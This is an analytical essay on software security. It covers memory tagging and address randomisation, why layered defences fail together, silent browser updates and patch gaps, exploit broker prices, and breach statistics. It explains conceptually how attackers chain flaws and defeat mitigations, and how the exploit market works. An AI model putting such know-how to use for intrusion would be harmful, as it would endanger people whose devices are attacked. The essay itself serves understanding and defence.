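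*Address randomisation* loads a program's code and data at different places in memory each time it starts. With 65,536 possible positions, a blind guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Attackers therefore look for a second flaw that reveals an address. One address is often enough, because large blocks of code move as a unit and the attacker can calculate the other addresses from it. Randomisation adds a step to the attack but does not remove any flaw. It is hard to say how many attacks it has prevented by itself, since vendors have used it alongside other defences.

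Memory tagging checks each access to memory as it happens. The processor attaches a small secret number, the tag, to every block of memory, and a pointer to the block carries the same tag. If the two tags don't match, the processor stops the program. In the thumbnail example, the 2,000 extra bytes would run into a neighbouring block with a different tag. In the video-player example, the system would give the block a new tag before storing the caption there, but the old pointer would still have the old tag.

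Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its memory-tagging specification in 2019. The tags have only four bits, so an attacker has at least a 1 in 16 chance of guessing one correctly. The scheme therefore depends on keeping the tags secret and on someone noticing the crashes that wrong guesses cause.

Apple judged the original version too weak to use against attackers and worked with Arm on a stronger one. Memory Integrity Enforcement combines the stronger version with memory allocators that keep different types of data apart, and with measures that stop attackers from discovering the tags. It is on for the kernel and more than 70 processes on every iPhone 17. Older iPhones lack the necessary hardware, though Apple says they get some of the software improvements.

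Apple's own attack specialists tried to break the design from 2020 to 2025. They took exploit chains that spyware makers had used and tried to rebuild them for the new system, substituting other flaws wherever a step failed. Attackers can normally replace one memory error with another, but Apple's team couldn't restore any of the chains. It also tried newer flaws that it thought were most likely to still work, and concluded that the few remaining effects were too unreliable to build an exploit on.

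This is strong evidence about known methods of attack, though it comes from the seller. An independent result in May 2026 was less favourable. Researchers at Calif, a security research company, demonstrated an exploit that gave an ordinary user of a Mac full control of the machine despite Apple's protection. They found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic.

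Calif's exploit starts from an account on the Mac, so an attacker would first need another way in, and nobody has shown that it works on an iPhone. Calif was also holding back the details until Apple had fixed the flaws, so outsiders couldn't check them. Calif doesn't regard the protection as a failure. It describes mitigations as a way of making attacks more expensive, and says its human experts had to work out how to get past this one because the AI model was good mainly at finding familiar types of flaws. Even so, a small team took a week to get past a defence Apple had spent five years building.

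### Why layers don't simply multiply

Suppose three layers stand between a hostile page and a user's files, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so the three together protect the files much better than any one of them would alone.

The result changes if in 1% of cases the attacker has something that defeats all three layers at once. For each layer still to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 9.1% of the time in the other 99% of cases. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.07%, which is more than ten times the original figure. If the shared cause turns up in 5% of cases, all three layers fail about 5% of the time, and the third layer adds almost no protection.

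Testing each layer separately would give 10% for each in all of these cases, so it can't reveal the danger that comes from what the layers have in common.

Real defences often share weaknesses. The renderer sandbox and site isolation both rely on the kernel to keep processes apart, and Reis and colleagues explicitly exclude kernel attacks from what their design can stop. An attacker who can reach a kernel flaw from inside a renderer gets past both defences with one exploit. Spectre also undermined more than one defence, but in a different way. It let a page read data that the browser's checks were supposed to protect, and Chromium's *Site Isolation* adds that reading a renderer's memory can make other exploits easier. That memory contains the addresses that randomisation is supposed to hide.

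According to Apple, researchers showed that the processors in Google's Pixel phones leaked memory tags during speculative execution, and the same weakness allowed attackers to bypass memory tagging in both Chrome and the Linux kernel. Tagging in the browser and the kernel therefore did not provide two independent obstacles to an attack that had to get through both.

Failures are also correlated across users. An exploit chain that works on one up-to-date phone will generally work on every phone of the same model with the same software. A 0.1% chance of failure is therefore closer to a small chance that an attacker can compromise any of these phones until the flaws are patched. It doesn't mean that one phone in a thousand is compromised.

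Layers are still worth having because they force attackers to find more flaws and keep them all working. A layer that holds can also turn a takeover into a crash, as Android's memory allocator did for the Rust flaw described earlier. But multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail requires good evidence that they fail independently.

### Updates that nobody has to accept

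A patch protects only the machines that have it. Patch lag used to depend heavily on whether each owner noticed an update, agreed to it and put up with the interruption. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, measured what happened when a vendor stopped asking users before installing updates.

They used the logs of Google's web servers, which record the version number that a browser sends with each request. For every day in the three weeks after a new release, they counted the users of each browser and worked out how many had the newest version. They compared only releases within the same major version, because people hesitate longer over larger upgrades. For each browser, this was the best result among its four latest releases:

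| Browser | How an update reached the user | Share on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Downloaded and installed in the background, applied at the next restart | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded automatically, installed after one click | 85% |
| Safari | Offered through Apple's general software updater | 53% |
| Opera | Installed by hand, with about ten decisions to make | 24% |

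After three weeks, 30,000 of every million daily Chrome users were still running an old version, compared with 760,000 of every million Opera users. Firefox had a larger share of updated users than Chrome for the first five days, perhaps because its prompts pushed people to restart at once, but that share levelled off much earlier.

Duebendorfer worked for Google, and the study wasn't an experiment. Chrome was only a few months old, and people who try a new browser may be unusually willing to restart it or keep it current. The comparison also leaves out Internet Explorer, which didn't report its full version number. Safari's own releases are a fairer test, since the users were much the same. When Apple began requiring a recent version of its operating system for Safari updates, the share of users who had updated after three weeks fell to 33%, evidently because the update had become more trouble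 to get.

Users who refused updates had sensible reasons. Some told the researchers that prompts arrived at bad moments, such as during a presentation, or that new versions broke things or changed how the program looked. They were weighing a sure nuisance against a small risk to themselves and, like Varian's anti-virus buyer, had little reason to consider the harm to others. Silent updates avoid this problem by taking the decision away from the user.

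Automatic updates also save the vendor money. Duebendorfer and Frei point out that a firm whose users all have the latest version gets fewer complaints about bugs it has already fixed and needs to test fewer old versions. As with Rust, the vendor benefits even if customers never notice the added security. But users lose control of what runs on their machines.

### Closing the patch gap

Silent installation shortens only the last part of patch lag. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can see a repair as soon as programmers add it and work out the flaw before users receive the fix. The delay between a public fix and its release is usually called the *patch gap*. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) examined the same problem in Firefox, where attackers had to pick out the security fixes from many more ordinary changes. It noted that good update design had already cut the wait between release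 and installation to a few days, while hardly anyone had paid attention to the delay before release.

Google has since shortened this gap. According to TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*, the median fell from 33 days to 15 within two versions of Chrome, after Google began releasing security fixes every two weeks. In 2023 it moved to weekly fixes. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, announced that from 8 September 2026 full new versions of Chrome would come out every two weeks instead of every four, and Google is also trying out two security releases a week.

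AI is a large part of the reason for the hurry. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions together. Attackers can also study a fix to find the bug and exploit it on machines that haven't been updated, and Google expects them to use AI to do this faster.

Google now estimates that it takes one or two days to assess, fix, test and release a security repair, but that can't be true of every flaw. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a release notice from June, includes a repair for a critical use-after-free flaw that Google's own staff had reported on 26 May. It says the update will reach users over "the coming days/weeks". A gradual release gives a vendor time to catch a faulty update.

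The user still has to restart the browser for an update to take effect. Duebendorfer and Frei named this in 2009 as one reason Chrome fell short of 100%. In 2026 Google still calls it a significant part of the risk, but doesn't say how many users are waiting or for how long. Its engineers are working on replacing parts of Chrome while it runs. Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac restarts itself when an update is ready and no windows are open.

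Critics of quick releases worry that they will introduce new flaws. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) cites a study of Firefox by Clark and colleagues, which found that rapid releases did not increase the number of vulnerabilities in the code. This is reassuring for a browser with a large testing operation, but it is weaker evidence about small firms that have none.

### Phones and household devices

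An Android fix passes through more companies before it reaches users. Google repairs the platform, but phone makers adapt it to their own hardware and features before sending it to customers, and they often stop doing so for cheaper models. In 2017 Google separated the main system from the software specific to each device, so that a maker could update one without changing the other. Even so, *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites a May 2019 figure of about a billion Android devices in use that received no security updates. The figure is old and second-hand, but it shows how many people can lack system fixes even when browsers update quickly.

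Chips add a further delay. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of flaws in Android phone chipsets, found that Qualcomm and Samsung produced patches on average within the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing. By comparison, it cites research in which half the flaws reported through reward programmes for websites were fixed within seven days. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a chip maker may have to test a patch on hundreds of phone models and get new regulatory approval for a change to the radio. Phone owners wait longer still, since the 90 days cover only the time until the chip maker has a patch.

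Automatic updates can still deliver outdated software. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) found that makers of smart home devices often released updates containing old versions of components with publicly known flaws. Even Chrome includes about 1,700 third-party components, and Google began moving all of them to automatic updating only in 2026.

### Attacks that these defences miss

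A sandbox stops a program from exceeding its permissions, but many attacks don't require that. A fake login page can run entirely inside its own renderer while the user types a password into it. Site isolation can't help, because the user gives the password to the wrong site. Logic errors can also expose data without breaking the sandbox. If a bank's website sends one customer another's statement, the browser will display it.

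Malicious software already running on a computer can also steal the cookies that keep a user logged in, which lets an attacker into the account without a password. Chrome has separate defences against this. In 2026 it gave websites a way to tie a login to one Windows computer, so that a stolen cookie is of little use elsewhere, but each website has to adopt it.

Some organisations delay updates because a new version might break software they depend on. Google offers them a version of Chrome with an eight-week release cycle, although Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns that exploits for flaws with a published fix are much easier to obtain than zero-days. The organisations' caution is understandable, since in July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed millions of Windows computers.

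Automatic updates also create a single route into every customer's machine. Software normally checks an update's digital signature to confirm that it came from the vendor and hasn't been altered since it was signed. The check can't detect changes an attacker makes before signing. In 2020, intruders used this weakness to plant a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. Thousands of organisations installed them, including parts of the United States government, so updating promptly exposed customers to the attack.

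## Do rising exploit prices show that software became safer?

Apple says that spyware makers spend millions of dollars on exploit chains against the iPhone. That cost could be a measure of progress, because a phone should become more expensive to break into as its security improves. Some firms that buy exploits advertise what they will pay, and their offers have risen greatly since 2012.

### Who buys exploits

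An *exploit broker* is a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. Police forces and intelligence agencies use exploits to get into the phones and computers of people they are investigating, and many can't build such tools themselves. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, many US agencies have a legitimate interest in hacking tools but lack the size, skills or focus to produce them. The brokers that have advertised their prices most openly are Zerodium in the United States, Crowdfense in Dubai and Operation Zero in St Petersburg.

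Some middlemen simply arrange sales for a commission. In 2012 one who calls himself the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit to an American government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15%. That example comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a list of about 150 prices that AI agents compiled from press reports, leaks and court records. The list contains mistakes, such as dating one seller's prison sentence four months too early, so some of its figures may also be wrong.

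The argument for treating price as a measure of difficulty is that the price has to cover the seller's work. Someone has to find several flaws, turn them into a chain that works reliably on many phones, and repair it when an update breaks it. If new defences double that work, the seller needs more money. If the work stays easy, other skilled people can do it too, and competition should bring the price down towards the cost of their labour. A price that stays high for years would then mean that the labour is expensive.

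### What brokers have offered for an iPhone

The most valuable product is usually a chain of exploits that remotely takes full control of an up-to-date phone. A *zero-click* chain does this without the owner touching anything.

| Date | Who published the price | Offer for a full iPhone compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Forbes, from a survey of the market | $100,000–250,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 |
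| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | up to $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million |

*Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats the 2012 range. *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (Schneier, 2019) records Zerodium's last increase, and the technology site 9to5Mac reported both Crowdfense offers and the $20 million offer. The other figures come from the AI-compiled list.

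The midpoint of the offer range rose from $175,000 in 2012 to $6 million in 2024, a factor of 34, or about 34% a year. Comparing the ends of the two ranges instead gives annual growth of 28% to 42%, depending on which ends are paired.

The AI-compiled list gives a higher rate, about 44% a year, for brokers' published maximum prices. It cites *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022), by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, without details of which exploits they included or how they allowed for changes in brokers' requirements. At that rate the 2012 price would have reached about $14 million by 2024, twice Crowdfense's highest iPhone offer.

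The two rates may not conflict. From 2012 to 2019, the offers in the table grew by 42% a year if the series ends with Zerodium's offer and by 50% if it ends with Crowdfense's. A paper published in 2022 could have covered those years but not the slower ones that followed. Crowdfense's offer grew by only 11% to 18% a year between 2019 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

Part of the increase also pays for a more capable exploit. In 2019, Zerodium offered $2 million for a zero-click chain and $1.5 million for one that needed a click from the phone's owner. The AI-compiled list describes the 2015 offer only as being for a remote "jailbreak", an exploit that removes the phone's restrictions, and doesn't mention a zero-click requirement.

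### What sellers received

Every figure in the table is an offer. Brokers have good reason to advertise large offers, which attract sellers and journalists and cost nothing until someone delivers a working exploit. Mark Dowd, who has sold exploits professionally, wrote on a conference slide about Zerodium's price list that the words "up to" are "doing a lot of work", as quoted on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

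Known sale prices are lower and less regular. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware firm whose files leaked in 2015, paid one researcher $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000 for three exploits against Adobe's Flash player between 2013 and 2015. It also paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit after the seller asked for $150,000. These prices, again from the AI-compiled list, did not rise steeply, but they cover only three years and a few products.

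The best-documented recent sales were illegal. Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, the defence contractor L3Harris's hacking-tools business, which supplies the United States and its allies, and became its general manager. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million. The Justice Department didn't name the broker, but Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that the Treasury has linked the eight tools to Operation Zero.

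Williams therefore received about $162,500 per component from a firm that was advertising up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain. The AI-compiled list treats this gap of more than a hundredfold as the most important fact in the study of exploit prices.

The comparison is misleading, because Williams sold components and the $20 million was for a whole chain. He was also selling stolen goods anonymously, which put him in a weak bargaining position. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, gives three of the contract prices: about $240,000 in 2022, $2 million in December 2023 and $500,000 in June 2025. Court papers describe the $2 million as consistent with a bounty that the broker, Operation Zero, had publicly advertised in September 2023, so in at least one case it agreed to pay roughly what it advertised.

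The $1.3 million is also low because the broker paid in stages. Under the June 2025 contract, Williams was to get $300,000 first and then two payments of $100,000, the last in September, but he confessed to the FBI in August. The full $4 million works out to $500,000 for each of the eight components, which is probably closer to what Operation Zero thought they were worth, provided they kept working.

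Staged payment addresses a version of the lemons problem. Charlie Miller's *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007) describes how hard it is to sell exploits legitimately. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw to prove that it works may give it away, and a buyer who pays in advance may get something useless. By holding back part of the money, the buyer gets a kind of guarantee that ordinary software customers rarely have.

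Miller had sold a Linux exploit himself. According to the AI-compiled list, one American agency offered him $10,000 for it, and another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux. He finally sold it for $50,000. These prices differed even though the exploit was equally hard to build in each case.

### How a price can double while difficulty stays the same

Suppose only ten teams can build a zero-click iPhone exploit chain, and each team builds one a year. At a price of *P* million dollars, governments want to buy 15 − 2.5*P* chains a year. The price settles at $2 million, where they want exactly ten.

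Five more governments then decide they need a chain, so the number wanted at any price rises to 20 − 2.5*P*. There are still ten chains for sale, so the price rises to $4 million, at which buyers want ten. The price has doubled, but each team does the same work as before.

The price would also have doubled if the number of buyers had stayed the same and Apple had made each chain take twice as much work. The ten teams would then finish five chains a year, and governments want five at $4 million each.

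| Situation | Work per chain | Chains sold a year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | one team-year | 10 | $2 million |
| Five more buyers | one team-year | 10 | $4 million |
| No new buyers, twice the work | two team-years | 5 | $4 million |
| Five more buyers and five more teams | one team-year | 15 | $2 million |

Exploit prices can rise because demand grew or because exploits became harder to develop, and the price alone doesn't show which. The number of exploit chains sold would distinguish the two, but brokers don't publish their sales.

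The bottom row of the table gives the best argument that prices rose because exploits became harder to develop. A price of $4 million attracts new teams, whose work brings the price back down, so demand can keep it high only while skilled people are scarce. That scarcity could last a long time, because the work takes years to learn and some researchers won't sell to brokers, but 12 years of rising offers are hard to explain by demand alone. Difficulty probably explains some of the rise, though nobody can work out how much from the offers.

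### Demand, sanctions and a surplus

Demand has grown. According to the AI-compiled list, revenue at NSO Group, the Israeli firm that makes the Pegasus spyware, rose from about $40 million in 2013 to $243 million in 2020. That is 29% a year, close to the growth in iPhone offers. Revenue can also rise because a spyware maker charges more to cover higher costs, but judging by the list, the price of Pegasus per target changed little and customers bought more of it.

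Buyers' habits also affect prices. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argues in *Crash exploit and burn* that American agencies prioritize accuracy, trust and stealth so highly that they rely too much on expensive zero-days. China's government uses shorter contracts and keeps using exploits after the flaws become public. An agency that insists on stealth will pay more for access to the same phone, however well the phone's maker has protected it. When Zerodium raised its prices in 2019, the news report that Schneier quoted cited both growing demand and the growing difficulty of exploitation.

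Operation Zero's offers are the clearest case of prices moving for reasons other than security. 9to5Mac reported that its $20 million offer for phone exploits might be inflated by the war in Ukraine and by sanctions, which discourage people from dealing with a Russian company. Sellers who risk prosecution want to be compensated for it. Less than two years later, the firm had cut the offer to $2.5 million, though phones had surely not become eight times easier to attack. In the same month, TechCrunch reported that a new start-up was offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone.

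The legal risk has since increased. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* describes this as the first use of a law against stealing American intellectual property.

Prices have also fallen because of a surplus. In 2020 Zerodium received so many iPhone exploits that it reduced its prices and then stopped buying some types, including Safari exploits and sandbox escapes, for two or three months. SecurityWeek's *Increased Focus on iOS Hacking Leads to Drop in Exploit Prices* quotes Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, who took the surplus as a sign that the iPhone's security was getting worse.

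His own account of the cause points elsewhere. He thought that more researchers were looking at the iPhone, and that public jailbreaks had made it easier for them to study. Both would increase the number of exploits for sale even if Apple's code hadn't changed. Zuk Avraham, the founder of two security firms, agreed that high prices had drawn people in. He added that researchers were selling quickly because they expected Apple's next processor to include memory tagging, which might make their exploits worth less. If he was right, the expectation of a safer phone lowered the price of attacking the current one. (Apple's version of memory tagging didn't arrive until the iPhone 17.)

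Zerodium kept the same price for zero-click chains throughout because only a few became available each year. The surplus of parts therefore did not become a surplus of complete chains, which is some evidence that combining the parts remained difficult.

### Expensive phones and cheap firewalls

Comparing prices for different products at the same time avoids some of these problems, since growth in the number of buyers can't explain the differences. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* lists Crowdfense's prices in early 2026. Crowdfense offered up to $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, and up to $50,000 for one that does so on a D-Link or Netgear router. It offered $5–7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, at least 50 times as much as for a firewall exploit.

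These firewalls and routers are called *edge devices* because they stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Just over half of the zero-day attacks that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 involved edge devices and security appliances. Low prices despite strong demand from spies suggest that exploits for these devices are plentiful. Google's description of the flaws supports this, since many come from basic mistakes such as failing to check input or a user's permissions.

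TrendAI concludes that exploits for edge devices are underpriced for the access they give. Even if these exploits are worth more than buyers pay, their price may still follow the cost of production, as the price of water does. TrendAI has a commercial interest, since it runs a programme that buys flaws to get them fixed, but the prices it lists are Crowdfense's.

The gap between phone and firewall exploit prices is therefore better evidence of improved security than the rise in phone exploit prices. It suggests that the rich firms that make phones have made their products harder to break into than many makers of network equipment have. The gap is still an imprecise measure, because buyers may pay more for a phone exploit when there is no other way to read the owner's private messages.

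The price of an exploit is also a poor measure of the risk to each potential victim. An attacker who uses a $100,000 firewall exploit against 200 organisations spends $500 on each. A $6 million iPhone exploit chain used against 100 people costs $60,000 per person. The chain's high price protects most phone owners because few of them are worth that much to an attacker, but it offers much less protection to a journalist whom a government wants to watch.

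### Counting the zero-days that attackers use

Nobody publishes the number of exploits sold, so the nearest substitute is the number that investigators catch in use. Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). The annual total has stayed between about 60 and 100 since 2021 and was lower before then.

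Better security can raise the number of zero-days detected in attacks. Suppose attackers break into phones ten times a year, using one new flaw each time, and Google detects them all. New defences then force them to use three new flaws in each attack, and they manage only five attacks. The count rises from 10 to 15 although the number of attacks has halved. Charrier and colleagues think something like this partly explains why mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, since several of the attacks they saw chained together three or more flaws. They also give another reason for the rise, which is that investigators now recover complete chains more often, and in earlier years sometimes found only one of the flaws.

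A falling count of zero-days is just as ambiguous. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intrusion, so Google believes the true number of zero-days in them is higher than the 14 it found.

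Other tallies differ too. Google's Project Zero, a separate team that looks for zero-days, counted 58 in 2021, which Tech Monitor (2022) reported as the highest total since the team began work in 2014. Project Zero judged that only two were novel and that the rest resembled publicly known flaws. Attackers could evidently still rely heavily on old ideas in 2021, when the advertised price of an iPhone chain had already reached $3 million.

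The methods attackers use are more informative than the totals. All the browser sandbox escapes from 2025 that Google examined exploited the operating system or hardware underneath the browser, including the software for two makes of phone graphics chip, rather than the general design of the sandbox. Attackers appear to be targeting these other components because the sandbox itself has become difficult to break, which prices alone could not have shown.

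### Has AI made exploits cheaper?

On the simple view, better AI tools for finding flaws should increase supply and lower prices. In the example with ten teams and the larger group of buyers, if an AI tool let the same teams build 15 chains a year, the price would fall from $4 million to $2 million.

Ondrej Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that valuable flaws must still be hard to find. Asking an AI model to look for a flaw costs pennies, he writes, yet brokers pay up to $9 million for a zero-click exploit chain, which can compromise a smartphone without any action by its user. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools, and he treats the maximum prices that brokers advertise as prices they actually pay.

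His evidence may also be too old for the question. The AI-compiled list gives the same $9 million as the top offer in Crowdfense's 2024 price list. The Crowdfense prices that TrendAI collected in early 2026 also come from the 2024 programme. A broker's 2024 offer can't show how the much better AI tools of 2026 have affected the market.

Finding flaws could become cheaper without lowering the price of a finished exploit chain. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on AI and the economics of flaws, stresses that the high prices are for "exclusive, working capability", which includes reliability, stealth and getting past the sandbox. Calif's attack on Apple's memory protection is consistent with this, since it still needed human experts. But the experts took only a week, and if AI speeds up their work too, the price of whole chains should fall.

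Software makers are using the same tools, which complicates the prediction. If AI helps Google or Apple find a flaw sooner, an exploit that depends on that flaw stops working sooner. A buyer who expected two years of use and now expects one may offer half as much, even though the software has become safer. Sellers would also have to build replacements more often, which could push the price back up. Charrier and colleagues expect AI to help both attackers and defenders in 2026 but don't predict which will gain more.

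A list of recent sales would be a better guide than these arguments, but the latest contract price Zetter gives, Williams's $500,000, dates from June 2025, ten months before Calif's team began its week of work.

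## Why do breaches continue if software is harder to attack?

Better-protected phones and browsers help people only if attackers get in less often or do less harm once inside. Records of actual break-ins can show, at least roughly, whether that has happened, while exploit prices can't. Those records look much less encouraging than the evidence about the software.

Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, tried to make sense of both. They sorted the available statistics into three groups: threat (how attackers operate), vulnerability (how easy systems are to attack) and consequence (how much harm attacks do). For each group, they identified the changes they would expect if defenders were gaining, then looked for companies that had measured them over several years.

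| Group | What should happen if defenders are gaining | What the figures showed by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Companies find intruders sooner | From more than 400 days in 2011 to about 12 |
| Threat | Attackers can rely less on tricking people | About 25% fewer breaches of this kind |
| Vulnerability | Fewer programs have serious flaws | Scanned programs with none of the ten main types of web flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 |
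| Vulnerability | Companies repair serious flaws sooner | Median fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 |
| Consequence | Fewer incidents | 6.5 times as many reported per quarter as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Smaller losses | Median loss 15 times higher than in 2008 |

Healey and Jain conclude that harm remains high despite progress in the other two groups. A few measures of harm fell. Insurers paid out less for catastrophic incidents, and ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, took in 35% less in 2024 even though they attacked more victims. Other measures rose. No country or US state declared an emergency over a cyber incident before 2015, and a growing number have done so since. In 2024 a ransomware attack on the company Change Healthcare led senior US security officials to meet daily for more than a week.

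### Indicators that can point either way

Some of these expectations can be read in more than one way. Healey and Jain count a rise in the number and price of zero-days as a good sign, though both can also rise because more governments want them. They also welcome Google's finding that attackers took 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and only five in 2023. They suggest that companies now patch sooner, so attackers have to hurry. But attackers may simply have become faster, which would put anyone who needs a month to install a patch at greater risk.

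In *Is Defense Winning?*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the project, Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) acknowledge that many of the indicators are ambiguous on their own. They look for several sources that point in the same direction. This protects well against mistakes in one company's data, but it doesn't help when every company would record the same trend whether or not defenders were gaining.

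Companies probably detect intrusions much faster than they used to, but an attacker who needs only a few days to copy a company's files can still do so before the company notices. According to Healey and Jain, detection times have fallen even after allowing for ransomware, which shortens the average without any improvement in detection because the gangs reveal themselves when they demand money. Verizon, the American telecoms company, also found a large fall in its own data, while IBM found a much smaller one. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, including some that may stay hidden for years.

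### What the incident counts leave out

The gloomiest figures come from the research firm Cyentia, whose work the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsored. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on public records of more than 150,000 incidents, including company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. The number per quarter rose from about 450 in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. (Cyentia calls this a 650% increase, but the two figures give a 6.7-fold rise, or about 570%.)

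Part of the rise is better reporting. Cyentia says new laws requiring companies to disclose breaches contributed to the climb in the early years. If the true number of incidents had stayed the same and better reporting explained the whole 6.7-fold rise, the public could have learned of at most about 15% of incidents in 2008, because any higher share would have grown past 100%. That is conceivable for a time when many victims had no duty to tell anyone. Better reporting is a less convincing explanation for the increase since about 2019, which Cyentia attributes mainly to ransomware and the pandemic.

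There is also much more to attack. Suppose a company has 100 servers on the internet, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Some years later, better software has halved the chance per server to 0.5%, but the company now has 300 servers. The chance of at least one break-in has risen to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%, even though each server is harder to attack.

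A fairer measure would divide incidents by the number of machines or programs that attackers can reach, but Cyentia doesn't even know how many organisations exist. It estimates that a typical firm's yearly chance of an incident rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. This estimate counts only organisations already in Cyentia's incident database, which leaves out every firm that has never had a publicly known incident, so 9.3% is too high for an ordinary firm. Cyentia deliberately chose this upper estimate because it is the more cautious one for managing risk.

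The loss figures are even less reliable, since most records don't include a loss. Cyentia's trend line for the median loss rises from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. But the median of the 2024 losses in the same study is $950,000, which would make the rise about fivefold. Cyentia also found a median loss of $28.5 million, 30 times as high, among 2024 incidents picked up by Feedly, which monitors news and other online sources. That median is higher because the press mostly covers big breaches.

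The overall trend also hides large differences between types of attack. The median ransomware loss rose 20-fold, to $3.2 million. For other intrusions into company systems, the 90th percentile loss (exceeded by only one incident in ten) fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. Cyentia calls the fall "dramatic and curious" and doesn't explain it, but it is one of the few signs that serious attacks of some kinds now do less damage.

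### Which companies became safer

Cyentia found that the likelihood of an incident fell by a third for companies with more than $100 billion in annual revenue and more than doubled for those with less than $100 million. In the summary at the front of the same study, the likelihood instead fell by half for the largest firms and doubled for all firms below $1 billion. Healey and Jain use the first, more modest figures.

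Large companies started with a much higher risk, however. Claims Journal (2020) reported an earlier Cyentia analysis in which each of the 250 biggest US firms had about a 50% chance of a breach in any year, compared with 2% for small and mid-sized firms. If the first figure fell by a third and the second doubled, they would be about 33% and 4%. The big firms would still be much more likely to have a breach, but there are so few of them that most victims would be smaller firms.

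Cyentia's records don't show why the two groups diverged. Cyentia guesses that criminals may have turned to easier targets, small firms may have gone online faster than they learned to protect themselves, or regulators may have pushed large firms harder. Big security budgets may also have helped.

Insurers provide a useful check because they know how many customers they have. Chubb (2026) reports that American businesses of all sizes made claims less often between 2020 and 2022, and credits better security among its clients. Since then, claims have become more frequent among small firms and those with more than $1 billion in revenue, but have been steadier among mid-sized firms. Insured companies aren't typical, and a $1 billion firm is far smaller than the firms in Cyentia's largest group. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that large companies in general are steadily becoming safer.

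Insurance data can mislead in the same way as incident counts. Firms with less than $50 million in revenue made 41% of the claims in NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, but that share is weak evidence of the risk each one faces, because most businesses are small.

### Exploits overtake stolen passwords

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, or confirmed disclosures of data to unauthorized people, between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers began 31% of them by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, and 13% by using stolen passwords or other credentials, down from 22%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credential theft was not the most common starting point.

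That year, Verizon began to count *pretexting*, in which an attacker invents a story to persuade someone to help, as a separate way in. Under the old method, the share for credentials would have been 16%. Credentials also remain important later in an attack. Attackers used them at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon tracks for getting in.

Before this edition came out, Healey and Jain had already seen attackers move from easier to harder methods in Verizon's 2025 figures, and they took it as good news. A criminal who can no longer log in with a stolen password has to find and use a software flaw, which ought to take more skill. Verizon's researchers give a less encouraging explanation, that companies are too slow to fix known flaws.

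Suppose that 20 out of 100 breaches began with an exploit. If the only change is that passwords become harder to steal or use, those 20 still happen. For them to make up 31% of the total, the other 80 would have to fall to about 45, which would cut the total by more than a third. None of the sources reports a fall that large, so more attackers must have got in through software flaws, unless the change in the share came from Verizon's sample.

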